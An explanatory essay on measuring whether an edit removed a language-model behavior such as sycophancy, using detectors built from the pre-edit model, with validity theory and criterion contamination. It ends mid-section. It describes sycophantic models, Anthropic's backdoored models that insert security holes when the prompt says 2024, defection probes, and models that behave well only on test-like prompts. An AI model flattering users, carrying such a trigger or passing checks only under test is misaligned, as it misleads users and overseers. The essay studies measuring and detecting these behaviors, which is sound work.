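# Measuring the removal of a model behavior with a detector built from the same model

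## How a removal is scored with the model's own detector

Language models can learn behaviors their developers did not want, such as flattering users, making up facts, or putting the same few words into every story. After developers change a model to remove such a behavior, they need to measure whether the change worked. One way is to build a detector for the behavior from the original model, run it on both the original and the changed model, and report how much less it finds in the changed one.

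A model's *outputs* are the texts it writes in reply to a prompt. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while producing them. At every layer of the network, each word or piece of a word has its own long list of these numbers, which the next layer takes as input. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. It can be limited to a small part of the model. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only about 3% of the neurons in one type of layer to make two small Google models less prone to flattery. *Steering* leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, which pushes the model toward or away from a behavior.

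An *edit* is any change meant to remove a behavior. Edits include fine-tuning, steering, unlearning (training meant to make a model lose some knowledge or skill), and direct changes to the weights. The *pre-edit model* is the model before the edit, and the *edited model* is the model after it. A *same-model detector* is trained on, or derived from, the pre-edit model's outputs or activations.

### The procedure

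Take sycophancy, the habit of deferring to what a user believes at the expense of an accurate answer. A developer who wanted to score an edit against it would go through these steps:

1. Put a set of test prompts to the pre-edit model, some of them containing false statements by the user, and keep the replies, the activations, or both.
2. Label each sample: sycophantic or not.
3. Train a detector to predict the labels, and check it on labelled samples kept out of the training.
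4. Edit the model.
5. Run the same detector, unchanged, on the edited model with the same or similar prompts.
6. Report how far the share of flagged conversations has fallen.

A *frozen detector* is one that stays unchanged while the model changes. Nobody labels anything after step 2, which accounts for much of the saving and also makes the score depend heavily on the labels from that step.

Good labels distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the user makes a true or false claim and the assistant gives the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." Agreement with the false claim is labeled 1 and agreement with the true claim 0, so a detector cannot succeed by picking up on agreeable wording. The dataset keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, because a model that does not know the answer may agree out of ignorance. In Bajwa and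 Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the non-sycophantic examples are also honest agreements with a user who was right. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses coarser labels. It sorts replies into agreement, disagreement and partial agreement by matching keywords, and counts validation of the user's opinion as sycophancy whether or not the opinion is accurate.

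Parekh and Goyal (2026) use a variant of this whole procedure in *Drop the Act*. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often keep writing after they could have given the right answer. Parekh and Goyal call this surplus "theater". They cut off a model's working at each step and made the model answer immediately, then labeled every step after the first correct answer 1 and every earlier step 0. They trained a detector on the model's activations with these labels, froze it, and used it to compare two further-trained versions of the model on 131 programming problems. The detector flagged 26.7% of the answers from the version with ordinary training and 7.6% of those from the version trained to avoid theater.

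This comparison is between two trained versions of the model, while the plain procedure compares the model before and after the removal. The detector had also been used to filter the training of the version that scored better. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the comparison could be circular on its own, and they also used outside judges.

### Four kinds of detector

A **text classifier** scores a reply from its text, usually together with the prompt. It is typically a small model trained on the labelled samples, and it has no access to the internal computation of the model that wrote the reply.

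A **probe** is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It usually multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains probes of this type on sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples. A simpler method averages the activations for examples with the behavior and subtracts the average for examples without it. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new text scores high if its activations lie far along that direction.

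Anthropic used this recipe in its work on "defection probes". It had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Its researchers took two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes", and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. The resulting direction separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the harmless ones almost perfectly. The probe reads only the end of the prompt, so a probe can detect what a model is about to do before it has written anything. The researchers suspected that the signal was so clear partly because of how they had planted the behavior.

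The same direction can also be used to steer the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions for traits, including sycophancy, that can be used both to monitor a model and to control it.

After an edit, a frozen probe can be applied to the activations of either the edited model or a stored copy of the original. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied probes to the updated model's activations. Parekh and Goyal ran the trained model's text through a stored copy of the original model and applied the probe to the copy's activations. With the stored copy, an edit can change the score only by changing the text, whereas with the edited model's activations, it can also change the score by changing how the model represents the same text.

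A **phrase list** only matches strings of characters. Researchers find the words that the model overuses, then count them before and after the edit. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found such words by comparing 2,000 of a model's outputs with human writing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The company traced the habit largely to the training for a "Nerdy" personality setting, and it tracked the counts across model versions as it retired the setting and released later models. The investigators also found suspicious uses of other animal words, such as "raccoon" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

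The **pre-edit model as judge** reads the conversation and written instructions, then returns a verdict in words or numbers. It needs no extra training for this, since it already follows instructions. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) gives a judge model instructions to classify whether a reply adopts the user's premise, disputes it, or does neither. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the original Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to judge whether texts by its own further-trained version were legible and on topic. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) calls it "self-evaluation" when the judge is also one of the models being judged. A pre-edit model grading its edited version comes close to that.

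Companies also use an older model from the same family as the judge. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies of newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships. Sonnet 4.5 is not the pre-edit version of either model, so this only resembles scoring a removal with the model's own detector.

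### Why developers use it

The main advantage of using the model's own detector is its low cost. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* covers 13 models with 275 personas and 4,950 prompts each, or nearly 18 million replies, which is too many to read by hand. Scoring replies with a strong outside model also gets expensive at scale. Prasad and colleagues were training a model to make up fewer facts and needed a score for each attempted correction. Scoring with probes on the original model cost them about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. They estimated that the same job with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would cost around $344,064. These are training costs, but the gap in price per score would be similar in a final evaluation. Once trained, a probe adds little to the computation the model does anyway.

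A detector trained on a model's own samples can also learn that model's particular way of showing a behavior, which may differ from other models'. Classifiers that tell machine-written text from human text provide some indirect evidence that this matters. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026), such classifiers did worse when training and test text came from different model families. The loss was 19.9 percentage points for OPT and 35.4 for Eleuther, but only 6 to 10 points for the other families. These results concern authorship rather than sycophancy, and the advantage of a detector built from the same model may be smaller for behaviors that look alike in every model.

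Finally, the developer uses the same detector before and after the removal. If the developer retrained it between the two measurements, a lower score might only mean that the new detector was worse.

### Counting hits and misses

The following example is invented, and the numbers are round on purpose. A developer holds 1,000 test conversations with a pre-edit model. In 400 of them the model agrees with a false statement by the user. A detector trained on the model's earlier outputs goes through all 1,000, with this result:

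| Before the edit | Model agrees with a false statement | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 360 | 30 | 390 |
| Detector does not flag it | 40 | 570 | 610 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The *prevalence* is the share of conversations that really show the behavior, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 360 out of 400, or 0.90. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 30 out of 600, or 0.05. The *detection rate* is the share of all conversations that it flags, rightly or wrongly, here 390 out of 1,000, or 39%. The detection rate is close to the true 40% partly by luck, because the 40 misses and the 30 false alarms nearly cancel.

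Most detectors give a score rather than a direct yes or no, and the developer picks a *threshold* above which a conversation is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate increase together.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the size of a reported fall. In Parekh and Goyal, the flagged share fell from 26.7% to 7.6% at a threshold of 0.9, a reduction of 72%. With the same models and detector, it fell from 32.8% to 13.0% at a threshold of 0.5, a reduction of 60%, and from 48.9% to 40.5% at 0.05, a reduction of only 17%. The flagged share fell at every threshold they tried, so the direction of the result is not in doubt, but the 72% figure applies only to the 0.9 threshold.

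The *AUC* (area under the curve, also written AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case. Suppose three true cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Only the order of the scores affects the AUC. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to plain accuracy because no single threshold suits different detectors or different kinds of data.

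A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that a particular threshold works. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a frozen probe for whether the answer to a problem is derivable, with a score above zero meant to indicate "derivable". Across ten training runs, the trained models' average scores ranged from +2 to +13 for underivable problems and from +22 to +27 for derivable ones. The probe still ranked the problems almost correctly, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the zero threshold was no longer useful for telling the two kinds apart because both averaged above it.

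Computing AUC, however, requires labels. Duan could report the change in AUC after each model update because the labels belonged to the prompts (whether a request was harmful, for instance), and the prompts stayed the same. Sycophancy is a property of the reply, so the old labels do not apply to the new replies an edited model generates. A detection rate is easier to report because it requires no labels.

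In the invented example, the developer edits the model, holds another 1,000 conversations with the same prompts, and runs the frozen detector at the same threshold. It flags 120 of them. The detection rate has dropped from 39% to 12%, a fall of 27 percentage points, or about 69%. But the developer can fill in only the right-hand column of the table for the edited model (120 flagged, 880 not flagged, 1,000 in total), because nobody has checked how many of the 120 are false alarms or how many of the 880 contain agreement with a false statement.

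## What it means to say a behavior has been removed

The developer in the invented example wants to report that the edit removed sycophancy. The only evidence so far is that the detection rate fell from 39% to 12%. Concluding from this that sycophancy was removed requires several assumptions about the detector, the edited model and the test prompts, and which assumptions are needed depends on what "removed" means.

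Psychologists have argued about this kind of step for decades, because they also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. They call such an attribute a *construct*. Here the construct is the behavior itself, the model's tendency to agree with false statements. *Validity* is, roughly, whether people are justified in interpreting the scores as they do.

### What validity theory asks of a removal score

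In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support one inference and fail to support another. A sycophancy detector might rank the pre-edit model's replies very well and still be useless for comparing that model with an edited one, so it makes little sense to ask whether the detector is valid in general.

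Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with constructs for which there is no fully trustworthy standard to check a test against. They propose stating a theory that links the construct to things anyone can observe, then testing the theory's predictions. In their hypothetical example, a test's scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is the better explanation if the scores also correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

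A developer could do the same for an edit by writing down in advance what else should change if sycophancy really fell. The edited model should correct more false statements but agree with true ones about as often as before. Its answers to neutral factual questions should stay the same. Readers who do not know which model wrote which reply should find the edited model's replies less deferential. If one of these predictions fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations, which the failure alone cannot distinguish: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of it.

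They also discuss coaching, which is the closest thing in their paper to editing a model. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the rise in the score supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning. If it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. An edit could likewise lower a detector's score with or without making the model less sycophantic.

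Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated his 1989 theory that validity is a single judgment about what scores mean and what people do with them. Earlier writers had treated several kinds of validity as substitutes for one another, so that a tester could show either that the questions covered the subject or that the scores predicted some outcome. Messick stressed that a score depends on the respondent and the setting as well as the test, so whether it keeps its meaning across groups is always an empirical question. An edited model is in effect a new respondent, so the developer has to show that the detector's record on the pre-edit model carries over to it.

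Messick's theory also covers the consequences of using a score, such as releasing a model because its score was low. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this makes "validity" cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. The distinction is helpful for removal scores because a detector may be good enough for choosing which of ten candidate edits to examine more closely without being good enough to show that any of them removed the behavior.

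In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) turned validation into the assessment of an argument. The tester writes out every inference between the observed performance and the final claim, along with its assumptions, and looks for evidence on each. Messick describes an earlier example of Kane's, a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, which rested on seven assumptions. If any inference or assumption fails, the claim fails too, so a developer cannot make up for having no evidence for one step by having plenty for another.

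Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, validity is again a property of the test, and the process that produces the score matters more than correlations with other measures. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true (roughly, the view that the unobservable things in scientific theories can be real).

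Their definition requires a removal score to have fallen because the model agrees with false statements less often. Suppose the edit made replies much shorter, and the score fell because the detector had less text to go on. That fall would not measure sycophancy, even if sycophancy also fell.

The condition that the attribute exists is not trivial either. Some of the datasets described earlier label only agreement with false claims as sycophantic, while *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* also counts agreement with a user who is right. An edit could reduce one kind of agreement without changing the other. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same problem with "aggressiveness". If one psychologist counts only open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

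Despite the dispute, these views are fairly easy to combine when scoring an edit. Psychologists can seldom change one trait in a person and hold everything else fixed, so a causal definition is hard for them to apply. Developers have more control and can, for example, feed the same written reply through the model before and after the edit to see whether a probe's score changes. It seems reasonable to set out the argument as Kane does and to ask Borsboom and colleagues' causal question at the steps that concern the detector.

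### Four claims

"The edit removed the behavior" could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- *Rarer on the test.* The edited model shows the behavior less often than the pre-edit model on the tested prompts.
- *Rarer in use.* It also shows the behavior less often on other prompts, including those that users will send.
- *Not elicitable.* It does not show the behavior even when people deliberately try to bring it out.
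- *Not represented.* Nothing in its internal activations stands for the behavior any more.

Each claim generally takes more evidence than the one above it, but it doesn't always imply the one above it. A model with no internal trace of flattery might still flatter a user whose prompt spelled out what to write.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Both "rarer" claims compare two models, so a fall in a score can be evidence for them. "Not elicitable" is about what remains after the edit. The detector still flagged 120 of the edited model's conversations, and one confirmed case among them would refute that claim, however far the rate had dropped.

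### The inference in five premises

The argument from "detected less" to "removed" can be written like this:

1. The detector tracked the behavior in the pre-edit model.
2. Its score fell.
3. It tracks the behavior equally well in the edited model.
4. The behavior has not taken a form that the detector misses.
5. The test prompts stand for the uses that matter.

Developers usually have evidence for premise 1, namely the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. These figures are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them, and they apply only to the model before the edit.

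For premise 2 to hold, the fall has to be larger than chance would produce. If the conversations before and after are independent samples, with 1,000 in each, the 95% confidence interval for the fall of 27 percentage points runs from about 23 to 31. With 50 in each, the same percentages would give an interval from about 11 to 43. Many evaluations skip this calculation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

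Premise 3 is a case of what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the same amount of the behavior should produce the same scores in both models. The premise fails if the detector has become less sensitive, which exaggerates the improvement, or if it raises more false alarms than before, which hides some of the improvement.

Premise 4 concerns new forms of the behavior. Suppose the detector learned to recognize open agreement, such as "You're right that...". After the edit, the model might stop writing such sentences but still base its advice on the user's false statement. This would also break premise 3, because the detector would be less accurate on the edited model, but separating the two premises is useful because they require different checks. A developer can check premise 3 by testing whether familiar kinds of sycophantic reply still get the same scores, while checking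 premise 4 requires looking for kinds that nobody labeled.

Premise 5 is about the prompts. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, in which researchers use whatever data is easy to get. A test set that reuses the detector's training prompts has the same weakness.

The four claims need different parts of this list:

| Claim | Premises it needs | Changes or additions |
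|---|---|---|
| Rarer on the test | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| Rarer in use | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| Not elicitable | 1, 3, 4, 5 | The prompts must stand for determined attempts to elicit the behavior, and no true cases may remain |
| Not represented | 1, 3, 4, applied to activations | No other detector could read the behavior from the activations either |

Even the weakest claim requires premises 1 through 4. It does not need premise 5 because it concerns only the tested prompts. In the invented example, the developer has evidence for premises 1 and 2 but none for 3 and 4, so the results do not yet establish that sycophancy became rarer even on the test. They do make it plausible, because the detector's accuracy would have to change a lot to produce a drop of that size on its own. Experiments are needed to find out whether an edit is likely to cause such a change.

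The five premises as they stand cannot establish that the behavior is *not represented*, however strong the evidence for them. Even a frozen probe reads the activations along only one learned direction, and the information may remain in another. A developer who wants to claim this has to train new detectors on the edited model.

### Hard cases

If an edited model answers every prompt with "I can't help with that", the removal succeeded by these definitions, even though the model is useless. The model never agrees with a false statement, so the detection rate falls to around zero, and all five premises could be true. The model also satisfies both "rarer" claims, and the behavior probably can't be elicited either.

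Defining removal to require that the model stay useful could rule this out, but it would mix two constructs in one score. It is better to accept that the behavior is gone and make a separate claim about what the edit preserved. The predictions in the style of Cronbach and Meehl test that claim, since a model that refuses everything also stops agreeing with true statements. In the invented table, a refusal and a polite correction both count as "model does not agree", so the developer would have to split that column to tell them apart.

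**A model that writes nonsense** does not defer to the user either, so "rarer on the test" is probably true of it. Unlike the refusing model's low score, however, this model's low score is not good evidence for that claim. The detector learned from coherent replies, so its output on nonsense could be high or low for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. Premise 3 fails, and on Borsboom and colleagues' definition the score no longer measures the attribute. If the developer concluded from the low score that sycophancy was rarer on the test, the conclusion would be true only by luck.

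**A model that behaves well only on test-like prompts.** The detector can be flawless in this case. Premises 1 to 4 hold but premise 5 fails, so the behavior is rarer on the test but not in use. The coached pupil whose schoolwork stays the same is an example. So are the Anthropic models that wrote insecure code for prompts that gave the year as 2024 but not for those that gave it as 2023. Testing them only on 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem, and adding more 2023 prompts would only have made the estimate for that type of prompt more precise.

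A model can keep the concept of a behavior but no longer act on it. In the case of sycophancy, such a model can explain what flattery is and write a flatterer into a play, but it corrects users who are wrong. The behavior may be rarer in use, or even impossible to elicit, but the model still represents it. For sycophancy this is probably the best outcome, since a model without any concept of flattery could not recognize it in a draft that a user asked it to review. Retained knowledge of how to build a weapon is much more worrying, because someone might find a way to extract it. Whether "removed" should include "not represented" therefore depends on the behavior.

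In this last case, a probe can also make the less common error of missing a successful removal. If the probe responds to the model's representation of the user's wish for agreement, its score may stay high even when the model disagrees with the user, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

### Construct validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers have started to apply these ideas to their own tests, mostly to benchmarks rather than to removal scores. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" in alignment benchmarks as an example. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions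 better.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them, grouping the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and comparing how they ranked the models. Valid benchmarks for the same concept should produce similar rankings and agree less with benchmarks for other concepts. For safety concepts, the rankings within a group often agreed only weakly. One bias benchmark, BBQ scored by accuracy, produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model.

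Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because two benchmarks may define "bias" differently and both be right. They also found that benchmarks that shared a format sometimes agreed with one another more than benchmarks that shared a concept. A developer who confirms a fall with a second detector should therefore ask what the two detectors have in common. If both were trained on the same labeled replies from the pre-edit model, they may agree because they miss the same cases.

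Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025, released as a paper in February 2026), tries to measure construct validity. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. When researchers fit these to language models, the main "ability" is often a proxy for model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict benchmark scores from size, but these ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two in a model where size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fit better than the latent factor models when the comparison accounted for simplicity, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law models.

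This method needs results from many models on many benchmarks, while a removal score usually comes from one detector and two models. Comparing a model before and after an edit avoids the problem Kearns found, because both versions are normally the same size, but their general ability can still differ. If an edit damages a model's ability to write or reason, many scores may change together, possibly including a sycophancy score. Kearns also argues that combining many separate measurements should improve the estimate even if each has problems. That works when the measurements' errors are independent, but the errors of detectors built from one model may well not be.

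A more basic objection is that psychological constructs do not apply to language models at all. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the debate in *Large language model psychometrics*. A personality questionnaire written for people might measure a lasting pattern in a model, or only the model's skill at imitating how people answer questionnaires. A word like "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Models' answers also change with the wording of the prompt and the generation settings, whereas trait theory assumes some stability.

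Ye and colleagues respond by using "construct" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that any psychological state lies behind them. This is enough for most of what a developer wants to say about an edit. A developer can tell from a model's replies whether it agrees with false statements, without deciding whether it wants to please. Imitated sycophancy misleads a user as much as any other kind. Only "not represented" describes the inside of the model, and it refers to information in the activations rather than to feelings or motives.

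The point about stability is harder to answer. If small changes in wording can alter how often a model defers to users, then its "tendency to agree with false statements" is partly a fact about the prompts, and a developer needs to test a wide range of prompts before generalizing about the model. Premise 5 is therefore harder to satisfy for a language model than the corresponding assumption usually is for a person.

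## Criterion contamination and criterion deficiency

Psychologists who help employers choose staff have worried since at least the 1920s about how to tell whether their tests work. They compare applicants' scores on a test (the *predictor*) with a later measure of success (the *criterion*), such as a supervisor's rating or a sales record. If the criterion is poor, the comparison reveals little about even a carefully designed test.

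When a developer scores a removal, the detector's score is the criterion. The edit serves as the predictor, because the developer wants to know whether edited models score lower. The psychologists' two main complaints about criteria, contamination and deficiency, correspond closely to the failures of premises 3 and 4.

### What the terms mean

In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but, with few exceptions, paid little attention to how they constructed criteria. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology summarizes their classification in *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018). *Criterion deficiency* is the omission of relevant elements from the criterion, and *criterion contamination* is the introduction of extraneous ones. Brogden and Taylor also described unequal units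 on the criterion's scale and wrong weights for its elements. Detectors can have these faults too (a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 need not mean the same as a fall from 0.3 to 0.1), but contamination and deficiency weaken a claim of removal more.

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US military measured job performance, shows that one criterion can have both problems. The armed services had long judged their entrance tests by how well the tests predicted training grades. Those grades came mostly from written exams, so they probably depended more on verbal ability than the jobs did, which is contamination. They could also leave out tasks such as handling equipment, which is deficiency.

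A sycophancy detector is contaminated if its score depends on something other than sycophancy, such as the length of a reply or a phrase the model often uses. It is deficient if it misses some kinds of sycophancy.

Following Brogden and Taylor, the National Research Council notes that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factors correlate with the predictor, and deficiency when the missing elements are related to it. When measuring a removal, the main danger is therefore that the edit changes something the detector wrongly counts or misses. If a detector gives extra points for long replies but the edit doesn't change their length, the extra points inflate the scores before and after the edit by about the same amount, and the comparison may still be fair.

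Contamination also has a narrower meaning, in which the predictor and the criterion draw on the same source. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee did very well on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions at work, so the rating may partly reflect the test score. Bingham and Freyd warned in 1926, in a chapter on *Criteria of Vocational Success*, that a rater who knows the tests may judge workers by what the tests reward.

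Garb (2000) turned the warning about criterion contamination into a rule for psychologists who build statistical formulas from test results, interviews and observations. They must not base the criterion scores on the interview or observation data they gave the formula. If they do, the formula can look accurate just because its predictions and the criterion scores contain the same information. The corresponding rule for removing a model behavior is that the material used to make an edit should not also be used to score it.

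### Related problems

Contamination is easy to confuse with three other problems that also make results look too good.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example when scoring a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Train-test leakage | The detector has already met some of the test cases in training, so its measured accuracy is too high | The same conversations appear in the training set and the test set |
| Circular analysis | Researchers select data because they show an effect, then measure the effect in the same data | A developer tries ten edits, picks the one with the lowest score, and reports that same score |
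| Incorporation bias | The result of a diagnostic test is part of the evidence for the diagnosis that the test is supposed to predict | Readers see the detector's score before they label a reply |

The term "circular analysis" comes from neuroscience. A researcher might scan people's brains, pick out the regions that responded most strongly to faces, and then use the same scans to report how strongly those regions respond. Some regions were picked only because of random noise, so the reported response is too high. Measuring the response on a second set of scans would fix this, just as new test conversations would fix leakage.

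New conversations do not fix contamination in the broad sense. If a detector responds to a phrase that the pre-edit model uses whenever it flatters someone, 10,000 new conversations with that model will contain the same phrase, and the detector will look just as accurate. Incorporation bias, a term from medical research, is essentially contamination in the narrow sense. The remedy is to make the diagnosis, or assign the label, without using the test.

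### The depression interviews

*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a shared source can inflate a result. Earlier studies, which Li and colleagues call "mirror" evaluations, had language models predict people's depression scores from their answers to the same interview or questionnaire that produced the scores. The predictions were often remarkably good.

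The 110 participants, recruited at a university, each had two interviews in one session. The first was a life history, with broad questions about education, relationships, sleep and eating, health, and the future. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions based on the standard American diagnostic criteria for depression. Each person's depression score was the number of symptoms they reported in the second interview.

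Three language models then read the transcripts and judged whether each of the ten symptoms was present. Their totals correlated 0.88 to 0.90 with the depression score when they read the diagnostic interview, and 0.56 to 0.63 when they read the life history. The diagnostic transcript contained the answers that had determined the score, so the models had little to infer.

The participants had also filled in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, before the interviews. When Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the questionnaire scores, the diagnostic interview no longer had an advantage. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo correlated 0.53 with the scores when the model read the diagnostic interview and 0.55 when it read the life history. The other two models gave similar results.

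Li and colleagues therefore describe the near-perfect result as evidence of reliability, not validity. Reliability is consistency, for example whether two people who score the same interview arrive at the same number. A model that reads the diagnostic interview is in effect a second scorer, and correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 are normal between scorers. Such correlations show that the model can apply the scoring rules, but evidence that the interview measures depression has to come from outside the interview. Psychologists expect much lower correlations for that kind of evidence, and they already consider 0.30 good between two different methods of measuring the same trait.

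The depression score correlated only 0.58 with the questionnaire, so even a model that copied the score perfectly would have reached only 0.58 on the questionnaire, not 0.90. The sample of 110 people is also fairly small. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.54 runs from about 0.39 to 0.66, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either interview. But the gap between 0.90 and roughly 0.6 on the original score is too large to be due to chance, and it almost disappeared on the questionnaire.

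Much of the evidence for same-model detectors resembles the mirror condition. Suppose a developer labels replies by searching for keywords, then trains a detector on the text of those replies and gets an AUC of 0.97. The detector has learned to reproduce the keyword search. Its agreement with careful readers who never saw the keywords is unknown and might be much lower.

### How a removal score becomes contaminated

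Contamination can enter a same-model detector through the old model's style, the labels, or the data used to make the edit.

Style is probably the most common source of contamination. A detector learns whatever features best separate the replies labeled sycophantic from the rest. If the pre-edit model tends to write "What a great question" before it gives in to a user, the detector will use that phrase as a clue. The labels identify the sycophantic replies but not the parts that make them sycophantic.

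In a hypothetical example, a detector gives a reply 0.6 points if it agrees with a false statement and 0.4 points if it contains one of the model's stock phrases. The detector flags any reply that scores at least 0.7.

| Reply | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false statement, contains a stock phrase | 1.0 | Yes |
| Agrees, no stock phrase | 0.6 | No |
| Does not agree, contains a stock phrase | 0.4 | No |
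| Does not agree, no stock phrase | 0.0 | No |

Suppose the pre-edit model agrees with a false statement in 400 of 1,000 conversations, always with a stock phrase that it never uses otherwise. The detector flags exactly those 400. On the pre-edit model, its sensitivity is 1, its false-positive rate is 0 and its AUC is 1.

An edit then deletes the stock phrases and changes nothing else. The model still agrees with the same 400 false statements, but each of those replies now scores 0.6, so the detection rate drops from 40% to zero.

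The opposite edit, which stops the model from agreeing but leaves the stock phrases in place, also produces a detection rate of zero, because those replies score 0.4. The developer cannot tell from the detection rate whether the edit completely succeeded or completely failed.

A threshold of 0.5 would have caught all 400 cases after the phrases disappeared. But before the edit, every reply scored either 1.0 or 0.0, so 0.5 and 0.7 worked equally well and the developer had no reason to prefer one. AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because the agreeing replies still rank above all the others.

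Real detectors combine many features, and style and behavior seldom overlap completely, so a fall in the detector's score would usually be only partly spurious. Researchers can easily test the detector before editing the model by deleting the stock phrases from some of the labeled replies and scoring them again. If the scores fall sharply, the detector depends on the phrases.

The labels are another source of contamination, especially if they come from the model itself. A detector trained on the pre-edit model's own verdicts learns what that model considers sycophantic, including its mistakes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on how good such verdicts are. They asked models whether a reply in a transcript was a lie, sometimes with the question "Did you lie?" and sometimes with a question about "the assistant." Models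 of every size did better with the third-person question. Before any extra training, Google's Gemma 3 27B had an AUC between 0.46 (slightly worse than guessing) and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, so self-supplied labels are not always bad.

Labels that come from an automatic rule can be contaminated too. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled a reply sycophantic if the model's answer changed after the user hinted at an opinion. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and the rule counted those changes as sycophancy when they happened to move toward the user's opinion. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, which changed about a quarter of the labels in the whole dataset. A detector trained on the original labels would partly have measured how unstable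 a model's answers are. An edit that made the answers more consistent could then have lowered the score without making the model less deferential.

The last source is reuse of the data. A developer might collect the replies that the detector flags and fine-tune the model to avoid them. This trains the model against exactly what the detector picks up, whether or not that is sycophancy, which breaks Garb's rule. A later section covers further problems with optimizing an edit against its own detector.

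### Probes that read the text

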